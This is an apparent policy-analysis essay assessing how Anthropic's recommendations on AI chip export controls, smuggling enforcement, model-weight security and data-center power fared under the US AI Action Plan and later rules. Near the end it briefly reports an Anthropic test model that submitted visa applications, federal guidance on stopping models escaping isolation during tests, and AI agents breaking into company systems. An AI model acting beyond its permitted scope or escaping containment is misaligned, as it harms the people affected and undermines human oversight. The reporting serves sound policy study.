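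The paper drew criticism in the US and in China. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputed its assumption that transformative AI will arrive in about two years, so that only what happens in that window will decide the competition. The objection is fair, because a temporary chip shortage matters much less if the competition lasts for decades. When Amodei published another article in September calling for curbs, the state-run People's Daily dismissed his position as commercially motivated in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

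Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips. But it also had reasons to keep quiet, because Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, and Amodei was attacking one of Nvidia's potential markets. Anthropic had also given up some revenue by no longer selling its services to companies under Chinese control. Commercial interest probably explains some of its enthusiasm for export controls, but that does not weaken the argument about chip supply.

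### The case for selling

The administration's main argument was that chip sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. When it reopened H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips to do this while holding back the best ones. Trump presented the H200 decision as good for American jobs and national security.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that if American suppliers leave China, Huawei will have a protected market where it can grow, improve its chips and spread its own technical standards. He compares this with 5G, where he thinks the United States gave up its leadership to China. Huang (2026) told senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He added that America should always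 get the newest chips first, and more of them than any other country.

The argument has some force. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips build up habits and tools that are hard to replace, and every Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei. If China is going to have AI chips anyway, the United States might prefer to make them and earn the money.

Nvidia's H200 sales in China have so far been tiny and have led to a write-off, although Huang said in May 2025 that the Chinese AI market was worth $50 billion. The government's 25% of those sales must be small too. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, but the company has told investors to expect no revenue there.

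Dependence is harder to assess, because China has bought so few of the chips. The plan could work only if Beijing let companies buy them, and Beijing limited purchases of both the H20 and the H200. That suggests it sees reliance on American chips as a weakness to eliminate, much as Anthropic predicted. Huang would reply that American restrictions led Beijing to this view. He said in 2025 that they had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors, which is plausible, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from somebody else.

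Even if Huang is right about the past, selling chips now would not necessarily undo the damage. China's government has seen Washington ban the H20, allow it and then demand a share of the revenue, all within about four months, so it has good reason to want its own suppliers whatever Washington does next. A stable policy of selling might have kept China dependent on US chips, but repeated changes probably encourage self-reliance even in the months when Washington allows sales.

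There is also evidence against Anthropic's position in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening its controls. If chips were as decisive as Anthropic says, the gap should have been harder to narrow. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, remote access to American chips, and the copying of American models' abilities, which lets developers do more with limited computing power.

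The controls may still have had an effect, since the gap might have narrowed sooner without them. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan put the lag at several months or more. He also reported that a lack of computing power was holding back Chinese AI developers, especially startups, and blamed both export controls and limited capital. A country can build a model close to the best and still lack the chips to serve many users or run thousands of copies at once. The memory bandwidth of an H20 or H200 would help most with those tasks.

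The evidence so far suggests that the controls have deprived China of a good deal of computing capacity without preventing its developers from building strong models. Anthropic's argument that chip sales will not stop China's drive for self-reliance is stronger than the opposing one, but there is less support for its idea that keeping chips out of China will secure a long American lead.

### The chip bills in Congress

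Congress may soon write some of these limits into law. Lawmakers want to attach three chip bills to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to be included in the act.

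The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of these bills for sales. It would ban exports to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and give those governments 150 days to align their own controls. It addresses the supply of Huawei's chips, since a ban on American chips leaves China short only until it can make enough of its own. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters track advanced chips abroad.

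In November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Lawmakers and advocates quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) thought the news made the bills more likely to pass. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced all three, and by July Beijing was denouncing the move to put them in the defense bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Although the relationship has no bearing on what a Chinese developer can do with an H200, it made it harder for the White House to side with Nvidia against Congress.

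The White House could still decide the outcome. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, against a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, and Congress dropped it from that year's defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has also opposed the new bills, arguing that they could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. The White House had not commented on the new bills when Reuters asked in November.

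Even if all three become law, they will not restore the control that Anthropic requested in March 2025. The ban applies only to chips at Blackwell's level or above, so officials could keep licensing the H200 case by case, and the ban would not cover the even weaker H20. Congress could try to stop individual sales, but only within the 30 days.

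## Chip smuggling, country agreements and export enforcement

Anthropic's other export requests dealt mostly with American chips that reach China through other countries. It asked for anti-smuggling agreements with countries that host large data centers, a lower limit on chip orders that need no license, and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights. The agreements and the lower limit built on the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department dropped ten weeks after Anthropic filed its recommendations. The government issued a replacement eighteen months later that is stricter than Anthropic's requests in some ways and looser in others.

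### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule a week before leaving office. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country's tier. The eighteen close partners in Tier 1 could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, in Tier 3, could buy almost nothing. Tier 2 included all other countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the United Arab Emirates. Each Tier 2 country could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, and its government could double that by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Trusted data center operators could apply for separate, larger allowances.

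The rule also put a new control on model weights but exempted open models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Under the rule, a country could sign an agreement to get a bigger quota. Anthropic wanted to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign one before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

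Anthropic was also concerned about small orders. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a license, and those chips did not count against the country's cap. Anthropic asked the administration to consider a lower limit but left the figure to the four members of the End-User Review Committee, who are officials from the departments that oversee export controls.

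### Thirty orders of 1,699 chips

Anthropic worried because a series of orders that needed no official approval could supply a large data center. Thirty orders of 1,699 chips each would bring in 50,970 chips, enough to fill a data center of the size for which Anthropic wanted a government agreement. At $40 million per 1,700 chips, they would cost about $1.2 billion.

The example assumes thirty different buyers because the rule limited each buyer to about 1,700 H100s a year, which Anthropic did not mention. A single company would need thirty years. The example also assumes that nobody notices if the thirty companies have the same owner, and that the sellers don't know either, since knowingly helping would be illegal. The chips must then all reach one place while demand for them is high.

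Arranging for 30 buyers to fill a 50,000-chip data center is difficult, but smuggling fewer chips is much easier. Three or four shell companies could each buy several hundred and ship them on to China. A lower limit on purchases without a license makes both schemes harder. At 500 chips, for example, filling the data center would take 101 buyers instead of 30. The lower limit also burdens honest customers, such as a university that wants 600 chips and now has to wait for a license, and the officials who have to read its application.

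### The rule's slow end

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The compliance research firm Kharon noted that companies would have had to comply 48 hours later. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one.

The chip industry had been making similar arguments since January. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft argued that caps would push Tier 2 countries toward Chinese suppliers. Anthropic defended the rule that spring and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Allied governments also resented being placed in Tier 2.

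The objections to national quotas are strong. A cap on Poland does little about chips that pass through Malaysia, and it annoys a country the United States wants as a customer and ally. These objections are weaker against Anthropic's proposal, since its agreements would have applied only to high-risk countries. The best argument for quotas and licenses is that officials can ask questions before chips ship, instead of having to find them after a sale and prove what somebody intended. That helps an agency with few people abroad, but each extra license also takes staff time, so Anthropic's request for enforcement money mattered to its other requests too.

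Commerce announced by press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also concluded that Commerce should have submitted its decision to Congress. BIS sent the White House a replacement rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

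Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the rollback made this older requirement unclear too, and that BIS issued guidance confirming it only on 31 May 2026. For a year, then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Southeast Asia could at least argue that it didn't need a license to buy chips.

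BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. This removed the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced, so Anthropic's request on weights counts as reversed. The Commerce Department still has broad powers over AI models, and in June 2026 it used them to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. But it now has no standing rule specifying in advance which weights need a license.

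### The Plan's recommendations

By the time the Plan came out, the White House had abandoned the rule that two of Anthropic's requests referred to. The Plan's text in AGORA contains a good deal on export enforcement but takes a different approach.

| Anthropic's request | Closest recommendation in the Plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 American chips | Persuade allies to adopt matching export controls; attach security requirements to exports of American AI systems | Changed |
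| A lower limit on license-free orders | Nothing | Left out |
| More money for BIS enforcement | Work with intelligence agencies on enforcement; monitor more buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion | Changed |
| Export restrictions on certain model weights | Nothing | Left out |

The rating for agreements is generous. The Plan's material on allies mainly aims to stop them from selling China what the United States will not, and it threatens secondary tariffs if they do. That matters for the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines, but much less for a country that chips pass through. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Emily Kilcrease wanted more emphasis on rewards such as faster licensing. She warned that controls reaching into other countries are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to get around.

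The Plan would have the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies look for countries where smugglers divert chips, then check more often that buyers there still have them. It singles out countries with no resident BIS export control officer. Agencies could do this without new money, so the recommendation falls short of Anthropic's request. In the same commentary, Geoff Gertz liked the idea but said the administration should keep pushing Congress for a bigger BIS budget.

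The Plan also goes beyond Anthropic's list. It recommends exploring features that verify an AI chip's location. It also recommends new export controls on components of chipmaking machines, because existing controls cover the major systems but miss many of their parts. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS cautioned that if foreign competitors can still sell similar parts, controls will only cost American companies revenue. That seems right, so the work on allies has to come before the controls on components.

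### The AI export program and the Gulf deals

The largest change from Biden's policy was a program to sell complete American AI systems abroad. Under an executive order that Trump signed the day the Plan was released, groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, software and applications, and federal agencies help with diplomacy and financing. According to the Plan, countries that cannot buy American AI will buy from rivals. About a week after the order's 90-day deadline, a Federal Register notice invited public comments on the program until 28 November 2025.

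Under the Plan, the packages must meet US-approved security requirements. In principle, these requirements could achieve much of what Anthropic wanted from a country agreement, such as controlling who uses a data center. But a contract with a company does not change a government's export laws, and changing those laws was the first thing Anthropic wanted.

The AI deals that Trump announced with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in the same week that BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, came closer to the agreements Anthropic had proposed. The White House said the UAE had committed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. These commitments resemble two of Anthropic's three terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain,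 a Saudi one, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. The public descriptions of those requirements are too general to show how strict they are, or whether anyone promised to avoid working with the Chinese military.

The United States could bargain with Gulf states because its 2023 controls already required licenses for advanced chips going there. Most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no license, so it had much less to offer or withhold in Southeast Asia. No rule since has made an agreement a condition for large data centers in high-risk countries, so Anthropic's request counts as not carried out, although the UAE accepted something similar.

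### BIS and the Megaspeed case

Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026. The administration had asked for an increase of more than 50%. Anthropic had asked for more funding without specifying an amount, so its recommendation counts as carried out.

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China.

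The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, is more troubling. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the government's chronology in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments were still promising to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

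That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

If Trump's account is right, a larger budget would not have helped much, because a political decision caused the delay, not a shortage of investigators. A lower limit on license-free orders would probably not have stopped Megaspeed either, because it was an established Nvidia customer and not a chain of shell companies. A license requirement for Malaysia and Singapore might have stopped it by making officials look at who was renting the chips.

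### Chip location checks

The Plan's idea of verifying where chips are has not become law, but the pending Chip Security Act includes it. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies, and location signals from the chips.

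A location signal works by timing. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is close. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A chip that answers that server in two milliseconds is not in China. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

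The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could meet them, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. His claim is easier to believe than the association's, at least for chips connected to a network, because the timing method uses ordinary network equipment and cryptography.

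The bill's weak point may be its flexibility. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the Commerce Department could choose inspections alone, and that the text calls only for "periodic" ones. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. The complaint is sensible, and a department that wanted to avoid friction with China could comply by doing very little.

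Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, since the chips are where they should be.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The government's most important new export rule controls remote chip rental, a step that neither Anthropic's submission nor the Plan recommended. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries a significant amount of computing power. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are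 exempt.

The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this figure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. That is less than half the 1,700 that a Tier 2 buyer could have ordered without a license under the Diffusion Rule.

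The new threshold has a loophole much like the one Anthropic described in 2025. It applies to each data center, or to a group that shares work as one system, so 66 unconnected data centers could each rent out 758 H100s and together supply 50,000. These would be bad for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but would work well enough for running finished models for many users.

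The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion. Buyers that are headquartered in the US or have a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Other buyers in these five countries need a license for orders of any size, which is stricter than Anthropic's request. Poland and Switzerland no longer face a cap or a general license requirement. The request for a lower limit therefore counts as reversed overall, but the government tightened the rules where smuggling was the greatest concern.

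The US government threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, rather than asking for agreements in advance. This may be quicker than negotiating, but it gives a government like Malaysia's little reason to share what it knows about its own companies.

The rule carries BIS's name, but BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This came days after Bessent's criticism over Megaspeed and looks like a vote of no confidence in BIS, which will have to enforce the rule.

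The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will decide which data centers count as linked. It also says some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deals are contestable. Cloud providers now have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and operators with several sites may have to separate the computing power they rent to Chinese companies from the rest. This is a real burden, but a license for the chips means little if a Chinese company can rent them. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the rule.

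## Security against theft at AI companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips could still try to steal a model trained on them. Eight of Anthropic's requests addressed that risk. Anthropic wrote that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get the model without needing the chips. The Plan adopted one of these requests, changed four and left out three. The Plan's most specific security measures protect government data centers, while Anthropic had mainly asked for help protecting its own data centers and those of its competitors.

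### What a thief would get

A model's weights are a file, and someone who steals it avoids having to train the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of eleven Nvidia H20 chips. Training takes far more hardware. A training run at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations would keep about 3,200 H100s busy for a year, even if they ran at full speed without a pause.

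But the thief would still lack the chips to serve many users. A stolen model also goes out of date. If Chinese developers are only two or three months behind, as the Asia Society reported, stealing a model already on sale would save them about that much time. Anthropic's claim about the whole export control system therefore looks somewhat overstated for most models.

The case for protecting models against theft is stronger when a company withholds them from general release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Anyone with its weights could use the model without Anthropic's approval and remove its safeguards.

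The rest of the industry said less about theft in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, submitted its comments eight days after Anthropic did. Its *FMF Response* (2025) called for security agencies to share information with one another about AI risks but made no request about theft from developers.

### The eight requests and the Plan

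The text of the Plan in AGORA has something close to five of the requests.

| Anthropic's request | Closest recommendation in the Plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share threat intelligence | An AI information-sharing center, led by Homeland Security, for critical infrastructure | Changed |
| AI companies, US intelligence agencies and allied agencies monitor adversaries' AI together | US agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Changed |
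| Make adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority | Prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Adopted |
| Faster security clearances for people in the industry | Nothing | Left out |
| NIST security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models | Standards for high-security data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies | Changed |
| NIST standards for confidential computing | Nothing | Left out |
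| Security requirements in federal purchasing that reward better protection | Nothing | Left out |
| A study of security requirements for highly agentic models, which act with little supervision | A research program on controlling AI systems | Changed |

The Plan came closest to Anthropic's recommendations on intelligence. It has the intelligence agencies work with the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices on foreign AI projects, but leaves out AI companies and the Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), whom Anthropic wanted to include. Leaving out the companies matters because they can see who is misusing their models, which intelligence agencies may not know.

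The rating for the study is generous. Anthropic wanted the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to work out what security highly agentic models might need. The Plan's program, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could produce better ways to control such models, but the people running it would not have to propose security requirements.

Only one of the Plan's recommendations deals directly with theft from AI companies. It calls for the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers so that companies can "actively protect AI innovations" from hackers, insiders and other threats. The recommendation is so general that officials could satisfy it with a few meetings.

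Oddly, the Plan sets no security conditions on federal purchasing, although it uses federal contracts to discourage "ideological bias" in models. A similar condition on security would have given Anthropic roughly what it asked for.

### Protecting government data centers

The Plan's data center standards must be good enough to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Many AI companies would struggle to meet that standard. But the standards are for facilities where the military and intelligence agencies will use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data.

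This does little to protect a model's weights if the same model also runs in an ordinary commercial data center, because a thief needs only one copy and will probably go after the least protected one. The standards could spread to commercial data centers, since some companies build for both kinds of customer, but the Plan has no measure to make that happen.

There is a reasonable case for the White House's choice. The government can set rules for its own facilities without a new law. AI companies have the money and the incentive to protect products worth billions of dollars. An industry-wide standard might also be a heavy burden on small developers whose models are not worth stealing.

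AI companies will probably spend less on security than the country would want, because if a foreign military obtained a company's model, the company would lose some business but the country would bear most of the damage. Strict security also slows down researchers who need access to the weights, and no company wants to be the only one working more slowly. Security requirements in government contracts would help with both problems, because every company that wanted government business would face the same rules.

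### How confidential computing works

Computers routinely encrypt data stored on disk or sent across a network. But a processor cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so most systems decrypt the data before using it. An administrator with enough control over the machine may then be able to read it.

Confidential computing reserves a protected area in the hardware for one program. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The owner of the weights sends the key that unlocks them only after checking the signature, which shows that the chip is genuine and is running the approved program. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, does the calculations there and encrypts whatever leaves. A data center operator who does not own the model sees only encrypted data.

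Anthropic described this as encryption "even during active processing", which is slightly loose, since the numbers are readable inside the protected area. The idea was practical in 2025 because Nvidia already offered a version on the H100. Standards would help because a large model runs on many chips, whose connections also need protection, and because customers need a way to compare suppliers' guarantees.

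The technique does not stop an insider who has permission to change the approved program. It also cannot hide a model's answers from the customer who asked for them.

### What the government has built since

The information-sharing center does not seem to have opened. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, said a draft memo was still going through the agencies and there was no timeline. The plans he described were closer to Anthropic's request than the Plan's wording was, since AI companies would probably use the center to exchange information and brief the government.

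IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing center, argued against a new one because AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and nobody sets up a center for each tool. This is a good argument about attacks that use AI, but it is weaker against Anthropic's request, which concerned attacks on AI companies, whatever tools the attackers use.

AI companies also fit awkwardly into a center for critical infrastructure, because AI is not one of the official critical infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that called for adding AI to the list and making CISA responsible for protecting models and data centers.

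Legal risk may discourage companies from sharing information. Homeland Security set up a new council for talks with infrastructure operators, but its charter omits the liability protections that members of the previous council had, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks was also close to expiring in November 2026.

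The government did build a different kind of exchange, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Executive Order 14409 ordered in June 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported its launch in mid-July. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* explains that the Treasury runs it and uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws so that software owners can fix them before attackers exploit them. The clearinghouse helps AI companies the same way it helps banks, by making common software safer.

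The order also made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Its text in the Federal Register does not specifically assign any agency to protect AI companies from theft. The closest provisions prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and provide for confidentiality and insider-risk terms for models that developers lend to the government. Those terms are sensible, since each government copy is another that someone could steal.

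In July 2026, the national security commentator Hersman was still arguing for an AI "threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). The closest thing so far is a reporting system planned by Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build it so that AI companies can give early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around a model's safeguards, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

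That would send information from the companies to the government, but Anthropic also wanted to hear what the intelligence agencies knew. CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without it. On 12 November the task force was still discussing standards for developers and ways to encourage banks and energy companies to report attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

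Some channels existed before Anthropic wrote its submission. NSA has an AI security center whose work includes protecting models from theft, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook for AI companies to share incident information voluntarily. Anthropic asked for a more regular and partly classified channel. That request counts as not carried out, although this could change within months if the task force delivers.

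Neither the Energy Department nor the Director of National Intelligence seems to have published the study of highly agentic models, so it also counts as not carried out. But CISA and the NSA addressed some of the same issues in October 2026, when they issued voluntary guidance on isolating models during tests and stopping them from escaping. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the guidance as the government's most detailed on the subject. AI companies had already promised independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems in a voluntary accord (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. By autumn 2026 officials seemed more worried about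 what AI models might do to other people's computers than about theft of the models.

Congress passed a defense authorization act in December 2025 that directs the Defense Department, in Section 1513, to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft and insider threats, and to build it into contracts. This is close to Anthropic's recommendation on contract terms and begins to carry it out, though only for one department's suppliers. In August 2025, NIST proposed security controls for AI systems, including one set for developers. These overlap with the standards Anthropic requested but are not specific to large computing clusters.

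The other requests are hard to assess from outside the government. Its list of intelligence priorities is classified, as is most cooperation with allied agencies. There is too little public evidence on clearances or confidential computing standards to say whether anything has changed.

### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a small, cheap version of its own model, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to build a competing model.

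Distillation does not give the copier the original model's weights, and the new model is usually worse than the original. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in initial training. But good examples of reasoning and programming are valuable in the later stages of training. The accusation comes from a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the copying helped.

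Most of the eight requests would do nothing about distillation, which requires only the answers a company sends to its customers. Stronger data centers and confidential computing protect the weights. The threat-sharing request is the exception, because Anthropic wanted those channels to cover misuse of models by foreign actors as well as ordinary hacking. If one company could warn the others about suspicious customers, copying would be harder, but it would still be difficult to stop because a company can't sell its answers without showing them to customers.

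### The October 2026 incidents

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through other companies' software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages, and the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

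If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its models worked. Standards for computing clusters would help maintain that separation, but they would not have protected the salary records, which a foreign intelligence service could use to decide which employees to approach. The incident is a little embarrassing for a company that had asked the government to "dramatically improve" security at AI developers, although it supports the argument that those developers need help.

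The other case involved an insider. On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of trying to record private conversations with a device hidden in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, traced it to the engineer with the help of its own models, and went to the FBI. The company had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not say why he wanted the recordings, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

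Encryption does not protect a conversation in a meeting room. The physical security standards Anthropic requested might have helped, but only if NIST had extended them from computing clusters to offices. Faster security clearances would have made no difference to this engineer, because the government generally gives clearances only to American citizens, and AI companies employ many people from other countries. The Plan's general recommendation mentions insider threats, but in this case OpenAI's own staff found the device, and the company caught the engineer on a camera it then installed in the room.

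## Electric power and permits for data centers

AI chips and models need data centers, which use a great deal of electricity. Anthropic's five energy requests were meant to help meet its target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. The Plan adopted the requests on federal permits and federal land but set no target. By late 2026, the United States had probably built about half of the 50 gigawatts, and Anthropic had postponed its own target date.

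### Where the 50 gigawatts came from

The 50-gigawatt target started from Anthropic's forecast that training one frontier model would take five gigawatts by 2027. Several American developers would each need that much, and running finished models for customers (inference) would take more. The submission does not show how this adds up to 50, but Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) gives most of the calculation. It puts the total for training at 20 to 25 gigawatts, enough for four or five developers, and notes that many experts expect inference to use at least as much, which would bring the total to at least 40 to 50.

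Fifty gigawatts would supply ten clusters of five gigawatts each. The largest American power plant can generate about seven gigawatts (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so a single cluster would take most of its output. The target is about 4% of US generating capacity but would be a larger share of the electricity generated, because many power plants stand idle for much of the year and data centers run day and night. At full load, 50 gigawatts for 8,760 hours comes to 438 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 10% of the 2026 generation forecast for American power companies in the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Real data centers run below full load, so they would use somewhat less.

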